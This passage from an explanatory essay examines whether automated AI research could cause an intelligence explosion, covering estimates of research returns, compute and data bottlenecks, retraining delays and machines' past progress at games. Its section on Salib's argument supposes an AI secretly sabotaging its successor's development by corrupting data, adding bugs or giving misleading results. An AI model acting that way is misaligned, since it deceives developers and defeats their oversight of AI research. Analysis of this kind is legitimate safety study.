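The last column shows the effect of a sudden speed-up at the start. If a company starts running very many copies at once, research might jump to ten times its old pace before any feedback begins. This multiplies k by ten and divides every time in the table by ten. A fizzle with the speed-up finishes ten doublings in a year, compared with nearly three years for an explosion without it. So over a small number of doublings, the size of the first jump can matter more than whether r is above 1.

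The values of r in the three rows are also close together. An r of 0.83 and an r of 1.25 give opposite long-run behaviour, but most fields don't have good enough data to tell them apart.

### Estimates of r

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this shortcut with more careful statistical methods and applied them to several kinds of software.

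Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish the number of tests per day. The researchers used that number as a measure of research effort and had about 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. The shortcut gave an r of 2.4, but it fails here because it assumes that growth has already settled at a steady rate. The careful method gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

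For four other fields they had much less data, usually one average rate of improvement over a decade or two. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
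| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Neither is machine learning. Also, the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a program needs rather than how much computing power.

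These ranges understate the uncertainty. Erdil and colleagues began with a deliberately vague assumption that put r anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, then updated it on a single measurement for each field. The ranges assume that the equation is right and that counting authors is a good measure of research effort, and one measurement can't test either assumption. The second assumption is doubtful even with plenty of data. For American productivity, they had 66 annual changes and still couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had made no difference.

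Eth and Davidson relied mainly on the computer vision estimate because it was the closest to modern AI. They also estimated how fast language models were becoming more efficient. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one had halved about every four months, partly because chips got cheaper. They settled on an estimate that efficiency doubled every six months for both training and running. They concluded that r is probably above 1 and that a software intelligence explosion, meaning one that happens on a fixed stock of chips, is plausible.

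Some of their evidence supports that conclusion only indirectly. The vision data measure the efficiency of training, but the feedback in the toy model comes from the efficiency of running the AIs. They argued that more efficient training should help at least as much, since a company can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model. That seems reasonable, but nobody had directly measured the r they needed.

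In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden ran the model many times with randomly chosen values for r, for the initial speed-up and for the distance to the best possible software. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the gains from more chips.

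Those percentages come from combining the authors' guesses, so they are mainly useful for showing what someone with roughly the same views should expect. In a comment on the paper, one co-author accepted that the uncertainty about the ceiling on software was far wider than the paper's range, and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions.

### Estimates for language models

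Anson Ho returned to the question with Parker Whitfill, also of the research group Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated r for language models in two ways and got values both above and below 1.

The first estimate for language models measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. Its central value was higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and its 90% range was above 1. But research on language models draws heavily on other fields. One part of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, came largely from work on computer vision. Counting only language papers therefore leaves out some of the research effort.

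Their second method used data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and staff one-third. With these weights, research effort grew a little more than threefold a year, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. The two rates are nearly equal, so r is about 0.96. This method also omits research at universities and other companies, which OpenAI's researchers learn from. If that outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, as seems likely, the true r is higher.

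The larger problem arises when compute stops growing. In the standard model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. But if research effort also depends on compute for experiments, and only the number of researchers grows, effort grows more slowly than S. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, an eightfold increase in researchers only doubles research effort. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, and all their central estimates are below that.

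Probably the most important disagreement in the modelling is over how much progress depends on experiments, which has little to do with how quickly ideas run out. Someone who thinks clever researchers could do nearly as well with the same experiments will compare r with 1, while someone who thinks progress depends mostly on experiments will compare it with 3 or higher. This is hard to settle from past data because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown together at the relevant companies.

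A similar dispute concerns how much research extra copies of an AI would add. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, assumes by default that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI copies. A commenter on the draft objected that running a second copy of an AI is not like hiring a second researcher, who brings new ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary engineer called Ava, who can be copied. A company that hires more people has to accept less talented ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the first and could retrain in a different speciality. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be worth about as much as a few engineers, but expected each additional copy to add less, because all of them would have the same blind spots.

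Both of them have a point, and which point matters more depends on the number of copies. The two-hundredth Ava at a company may well be better than its two-hundredth hire. But the models apply the same proportion to the ten-millionth copy, and nobody has experience of a research group near that size.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He argues against the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He thinks this claim is extraordinary enough to need strong evidence, and that its leading defenders have offered very little.

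He first argues that most versions of an intelligence explosion require growth that keeps getting faster. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow. But accelerating growth tends not to last. World population grew roughly hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 a well-known model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

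Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt Chalmers's defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Turing, who helped to invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything.

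Bostrom gives more detail, and Thorstad finds much of it plausible but too weak to support the conclusion. For example, Bostrom suggests that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to improve, because its makers could simplify it to run faster. Thorstad agrees that the first few improvements might come quickly. But the example doesn't show that they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence, and Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns.

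These criticisms seem right. Chalmers and Bostrom show how AI might improve quickly for a while, but neither measures how long the rapid improvement would last. The later estimates of r were meant to supply that missing evidence, and Thorstad's general reasons for doubt are weaker objections to those estimates.

One of those reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. The growth models already include this effect as the exponent *b*. In the computer vision estimate, *b* is about 1, so the same researchers made progress half as fast after each doubling of efficiency. The median r was still above 1 because research effort had grown more slowly than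 efficiency.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows that diminishing returns alone don't imply an r below 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the research needed to keep this up rose eighteenfold. Research productivity fell severely, but output still doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Chips didn't explode in the way the models describe, because a better chip did little of the research for the next one.

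He also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. His chess example depends on the scale, though, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A gap of 400 points always means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to that of a fixed opponent rises exponentially.

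The problem is more serious for the models than the chess example suggests. S measures how much work AI gets out of a chip, so a thousandfold rise in S could mean just a thousand times as many equally clever AIs. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page, would have little effect on the world. Eth and Davidson try to include better thinking by counting an improvement in quality as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's total output as a doubling in efficiency would. This is a sensible definition, but nobody knows how to measure whether, for example, an AI that is twice as clever is worth two researchers or two hundred.

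*Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks Thorstad's arguments remove the danger. But it concedes a good deal on whether AI would become vastly superhuman, since Thorstad was attacking the strong version.

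He is also right that past data cannot show that r will stay the same. The computer vision data cover about thirteen doublings of efficiency. An explosion through several orders of magnitude would need about thirteen more, after people had already found the easier ideas.

### Two changes to the model in 2026

Work published in 2026 has changed the structure of the model, and these changes matter as much as the value of r. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that there must be a limit to how fast progress can get by adding researchers, whereas the standard equation has no such limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and then make further changes based on the results.

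Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AIs can usefully apply at once. Better tools raise the limit. For example, software that coordinates a team of AI agents lets more of them work on one project without repeating each other. Three outcomes are then possible when r is above 1:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds and progress explodes.
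- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

With fixed inputs, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises. He suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and recording when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

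The other change makes an explosion easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI software as part of the wider economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software leads to better chips, and higher economic output pays for more research of every kind. Growth can therefore explode even if feedback from software research alone is too weak to overcome diminishing returns, as long as the combined feedback is strong enough. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years.

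No real economy reaches infinite output, so the six years mark the point at which the equations stop applying. The simulation is more useful as a reply to Ho and Whitfill, who showed that a software explosion might fail if compute stayed fixed. Compute is unlikely to stay fixed if AI is earning money and helping to design chips. However, the feedback loops that the simulation adds pass through factories and markets, and probably take longer than a change to software.

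### From r to a deadline

Even if r were known exactly, the time to vastly superhuman AI would depend on how many doublings of software that level takes. Eth and Davidson guess that once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency might double in a month or two. Starting from one month, and again with the growth rate changing after each doubling, the standard model gives:

| r | Ten doublings | Thirty doublings |
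|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | about 1,800 years |

With an r of 3, the last twenty doublings together take less than a day, so the distance hardly affects the time, whereas the time depends heavily on it when r is 0.7. Published estimates of r for AI software span all or nearly all of this range. Limits on software, chips and experiments would take effect long before some of these numbers were reached, particularly those in the top row.

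A fizzle can still be fast at first. In the bottom row, the first five doublings take about 300 days and improve software roughly thirtyfold. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to a year of AI progress at the pace of early 2025, when more chips and spending also contributed. It would happen when AI could already do everything AI researchers do.

If ten doublings were enough, AI would become vastly superhuman within Kruel's deadline of five years in all three rows, but even in the top row it would take far longer than "days". With an r of 3, ten doublings would fit into a week only if the first took less than three days. Someone who gives a high probability to "days" therefore has to assume that the initial speed-up is enormous, that r is much higher, or that only a few doublings are needed, and the published estimates of r don't support any of these.

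## What could slow self-improvement

AI research needs chips, data, time and, for now, people. Any of these can become a bottleneck that limits progress, however clever the researchers are. Most growth models treat research as a single quantity of effort, so they don't represent these inputs separately.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast progress would accelerate without bottlenecks. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation starts from the recent pace, at which software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, and uses past estimates of the returns to research. Once AI did all the research, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now. Bottlenecks would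 slow this acceleration, and some could prevent it.

### Work that AI can't do yet

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 90% of AI research 100 times as fast. In a project that used to take 100 days, 90 days of work would shrink to 0.9, but the other ten days would remain. The project would take 10.9 days, making it only about nine times as fast. If AI instead did its 90% 1,000 times as fast, the whole project would be only 9.9 times as fast.

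The law also implies that early automation brings little. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of its research and development work with people supervising only in broad terms, and that by August the figure was 26%. If that 26% took no time at all and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. (AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the actual speed-up could be larger.)

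The need for human work would slow self-improvement less if the automated share of tasks kept rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a growth model, where each 1% improvement in AI technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If that share starts at 10%, Amdahl's law initially limits the speed-up to a factor of 10. If μ is 1, ten doublings of the technology reduce the share to about 0.01% and raise the limit to about 10,000. If μ is 0.2, ten doublings reduce the share only to 2.5% and raise the limit to 40.

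Nobody has measured μ, and Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. μ may well fall over time, because the last tasks left to people are probably the ones AI finds hardest. For example, if AI is bad at choosing which experiments to run, a million fast copies that choose badly may be worth less than one good researcher. But AI would only have to match people at these tasks to remove the obstacle, because it could then do them at machine speed. Amdahl's law is therefore mainly a reason to expect a delay before full automation. It gives little reason to expect slow progress afterwards, unless some tasks can never be automated.

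In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones considers the strength of bottlenecks as well as the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them. Fast work can sometimes make up for slow work, as when better planning makes an experiment unnecessary, but Amdahl's law assumes that it never can.

The same arithmetic applies to the software that AI improves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that can improve only some parts of the training process. If two parts each use half the compute and the AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. They expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other part too. AI will probably help most with improvements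 that take little compute to test, such as running an existing model more efficiently, and less with new network designs, which take a lot.

### Compute for experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. In AI research, the inputs are thought and the compute for experiments. These are substitutes if careful researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments, and complements if good ideas go untested for lack of chips.

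Economists measure how easily compute can replace staff with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed how much depends on σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, even an infinite number of AI researchers produces a limited amount of research. An intelligence explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They thought this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, compute sets no such limit, and the outcome depends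 on the returns to research.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and compute prices from chip rental costs. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They had no direct figures for research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

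In one fitted version of the model, research depends on the raw amount of compute, and in the other, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest training run.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
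| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but all these negative values are within the margin of error of zero. So thought and compute are usually strong substitutes in the first version, but they are almost perfect complements in the second.

The same history leads to different conclusions in the two versions. In one, compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers. In the other, the largest training runs grew so much that experiments near their size became more expensive relative to researchers' wages. Companies kept paying for those experiments, which suggests that compute and researchers are complements.

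The assumed ratio of one third is the weakest part of the data. A different but constant ratio would leave both estimates of σ unchanged, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. A fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second version provides little evidence about what happens when that number changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

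Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, starts instead from estimates of σ in other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Davidson calculated how fast AI software could progress with today's compute and unlimited AI researchers, assuming that thought and compute matter equally now. The last column below divides ten years by that maximum pace.

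| σ | Maximum pace compared with today | Ten years' progress would take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 5 years |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.5 years |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 20 months |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 4 months |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 4 days |

These times are too short because they ignore that ideas get harder to find. Still, complementarity has to be quite strong to rule out ten years' progress within Kruel's five-year deadline, though mild complementarity is enough to rule out "days".

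Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible. A very large number of clever researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop failing experiments early and make every step more efficient. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Manufacturing studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and don't cover workers who get cleverer.

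A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that the compute these need grows with the frontier. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell each year for a decade, yet progress didn't slow. This is a good argument, but the number of researchers grew very quickly over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

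He concluded that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. (Effective compute counts better software as if it were more chips.)

Small experiments can also miss valuable innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many gains in training efficiency depend on scale. An innovation that looks modest in a small model can be very valuable in a large one, so researchers may not recognise it until they have used a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper's estimates that pre-training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If compute stopped growing, progress in software might slow too.

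The most serious objection to an explosion on fixed hardware may be that software progress depends partly on growth in training compute. In a later article on data bottlenecks, Forethought accepts that software progress might be only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, the returns to research, and could "very plausibly" block the explosion. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. Halving these gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion.

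Cunningham and colleagues suggest that self-improvement might continue even if compute stayed fixed. Researchers may have found methods that suit ever larger models because they knew larger models were coming. With fixed compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit the compute they had. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

### Time that thinking can't remove

Training a leading model takes about three months, and its developers can't use it until training ends. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines how much this delay could slow self-improvement.

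Suppose software has to double in efficiency five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model faster. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration still happens but takes about 20% longer.

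This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months the equations take to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
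| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Even in the last row, which also starts from faster progress than the others, the explosion takes months, not days. The main way to avoid this delay is to improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools, doing further post-training or reducing the cost of running it. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much improvement these methods can bring.

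Data may also take time to collect. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 there will be too little internet data to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, which a program can check. This method also suits AI research fairly well, because an AI can make a change and test whether it helps. Biology is slower because experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who answered Kruel's questions, also thought an AI would need the real world to improve.

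Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" from "broad" acceleration. AI might quickly get better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while its other abilities improved much more slowly. Vastly superhuman ability, as defined here, includes science and engineering, so a narrow acceleration would not be enough to reach it.

Forethought's article on data describes two further obstacles. First, developers can now improve their training data by collecting work from human experts, but once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. Second, AI learned today's research methods from a huge number of human explanations and programs, but if it invented a replacement for the Transformer, there would be no such material to learn from. The article calls this second obstacle a "paradigm tax".

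The article argues that these delays would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. If three steps would have taken eight, four and two months, and each takes 50% longer, they take twelve, six and three. Each step still takes half as long as the one before. This assumes that every step is lengthened by the same factor. If the factor doubled at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, all three steps would take twelve months and the acceleration would disappear. The article gives reasons to expect a roughly constant factor, but no measurements.

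Self-improvement is slower through better hardware than through better software. Software is the classic case among the three feedback loops that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years, as Chan and colleagues point out. AI can speed up chip design much more easily than factory construction. Politics can add further delays. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

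### How efficient software can become

Software can't improve forever on a fixed number of chips, because some operations have to happen in order and every calculation takes some time and energy. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 for this reason, but they don't know how much progress is possible before it does.

Some parts of AI software are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. A kernel that already uses 50% of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other parts of the software have no such obvious limit. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

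In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden guessed that after AI had taken over all the research, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limit, which is between 20 and 53 doublings. If getting from professional level to vastly superhuman AI takes only ten doublings, the limit wouldn't matter even at the low end of this range, but it might if getting there takes thirty.

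The range is so wide because nobody knows how efficient AI software could become. The closest thing to a benchmark is human learning, which needs far less data than AI training. It shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that a program on today's chips could match it, and humans may not be near the limit themselves. Some limit will certainly stop the acceleration eventually, but there is little evidence on whether that will happen before or after AI becomes vastly superhuman.

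### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

All of these obstacles concern what an AI could do. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself might have good reason not to. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

The usual argument is that an AI with almost any goal would improve itself, because a more capable system is better at achieving goals. Salib accepts the standard case that advanced AI is dangerous to people, and applies it to an AI that could improve itself. People don't know how to ensure that a very capable AI has the goals they intended. An AI that builds a more capable successor has the same problem, and the successor might compete with it for resources or destroy it.

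Salib's example is an AI trained to make paper clips. Training rewards it for bending metal into the right shape, so its goal may become bending metal instead of making paper clips. It then trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is faster, and casting becomes its goal. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the first AI, whose goal was bending metal, it is a dangerous failure. Researchers have seen simpler versions of this problem. They trained one AI to open chests with keys in places that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

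Salib thinks an AI would learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve itself, and last to make a successor safe, because each is harder than the one before. If so, it would understand the risk before it could prevent it, and would put off improving itself. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

AI systems currently have very little control over their successors, because people decide which models to train. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels without any self-improving AI. He also doesn't count narrow AI tools that people use to improve AI as self-improving. His argument therefore applies to an AI that makes its own decisions about its successor, not to a company that uses AI to build the next model.

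On this argument, an AI could slow a company down only by refusing the work or sabotaging it. If it refused openly, the company could retrain it or use another model. Salib suggests that AIs might secretly corrupt data, add bugs or produce misleading results. But if the company is going to replace an AI anyway, the AI may serve its own goals better by influencing its successor than by delaying it. Chan and colleagues list this among the dangers of automated research, warning that an AI with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of the next one.

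The argument is also weaker for changes that don't involve new training. Salib thinks an AI could move to faster hardware relatively safely, although this could still give it new goals. The same is probably true of a better scaffold. He is less sure that making copies is safe, because they would compete with an AI whose goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*.

Salib's reasoning will matter more if companies let AI decide what to train. Companies have the same reason not to build something they can't control, but competition pushes them to build it anyway. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, which would slow self-improvement, as Salib expects the AIs themselves to do.

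### Which obstacles could stop an acceleration

If hardware stays fixed, the need for experiments could stop an acceleration in AI progress, either because extra thinking helps little without extra compute or because software progress depends on compute continuing to grow. A group of research tasks that AI never learns to do could also stop it. The limit on how much software can improve will certainly stop it at some point, and companies or governments could decide to stop it at any time. An AI's own reluctance to improve itself probably couldn't stop it, as long as people choose what to train.

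Training runs and the shortage of data look more like delays. On present evidence, they would make each step longer, but later steps could still be shorter than earlier ones. In Davidson's model with three software doublings for each doubling of pace, a first training run of 100 days lengthens the total from five months to sixteen. If scarce data made every step 50% longer again, the total would be roughly two years. That would be well within Kruel's five years, but far longer than "days".

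Chip building belongs in both groups. It is too slow to contribute much to an explosion that lasts a few months. But if a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration, new chips could start it again, as fast as people and machines can build factories and power stations.

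## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Machines have already surpassed people at many single skills. Where records exist, we can measure the time between the first program that played like a beginner and the first that beat the champion. That time has varied enormously. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion, while one later program started with random moves and surpassed every human player within four hours.

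### Einstein and the village idiot

The best-known argument for a quick crossing is a drawing that Yudkowsky used in his lectures and described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It shows a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and a long empty stretch to the right. The village idiot's brain has the same parts as Einstein's, and Yudkowsky thought minor genetic adjustments might account for the difference. A chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein seems to people like the whole scale of intelligence because they deal only with other people in daily life. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be way off on the right.

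Yudkowsky compared brain designs in his essay and made no forecast, but many readers inferred one. Scott Alexander, who at first found the argument very convincing, spelled out the forecast: if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. This follows only if a small difference in design takes little time to engineer, which is doubtful because a small change can take decades to find. One way to check is to look at the history of individual skills.

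### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has collected dates for a range of skills.

| Skill | Lower level | Upper level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beating novices, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Beating the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
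| StarCraft (a video game) | Beating a new player, 1998 | Beating a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with specialists, 2016 | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best records, because players have Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, the highest rating any person has reached, as the top of the human range. It puts the year machines passed the top at 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Its date for machines reaching a beginner's rating is less certain, because it comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999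 book, and another unsourced graph has a machine above 1,000 in about 1950.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* has a firmer starting point, a Swedish list of computer ratings on which the best program of 1984 had 1631 points. We can use this to estimate how long programs took to climb from professional level, where Kruel's question starts. A professional's rating is about 2200. If programs gained rating points steadily between 1984 and 2006, they passed 2200 in about 1994 and needed another 12 years to pass the best human. After that they kept improving, but more slowly, gaining about 47 rating points a year compared with 58 before. By 2020 the top program had a rating of 3558, and the best human player on record would score about one point against it for every fifty it scored. So the climb from professional to vastly superhuman chess took roughly 26 years.

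The other dates are rougher. Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. But progress was certainly slow for a long time. Alexander recalled that the best Go program of 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start.

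AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts from a program that appeared on television in 1956 to a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook never beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its starting date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Its end date is that of a win over one strong professional, so AI may not have fully crossed the human range by then.

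Programs crossed the human range unusually quickly in labelling photographs, taking three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the lower end of that range at 81%, the median accuracy of five people, drawn from AI Impacts and their friends, who had five guesses for each picture. The upper end is 94.9%, the accuracy of one person who had practised on several hundred pictures. But nobody competes at labelling photographs, so one practised volunteer is a much lower standard than a world champion.

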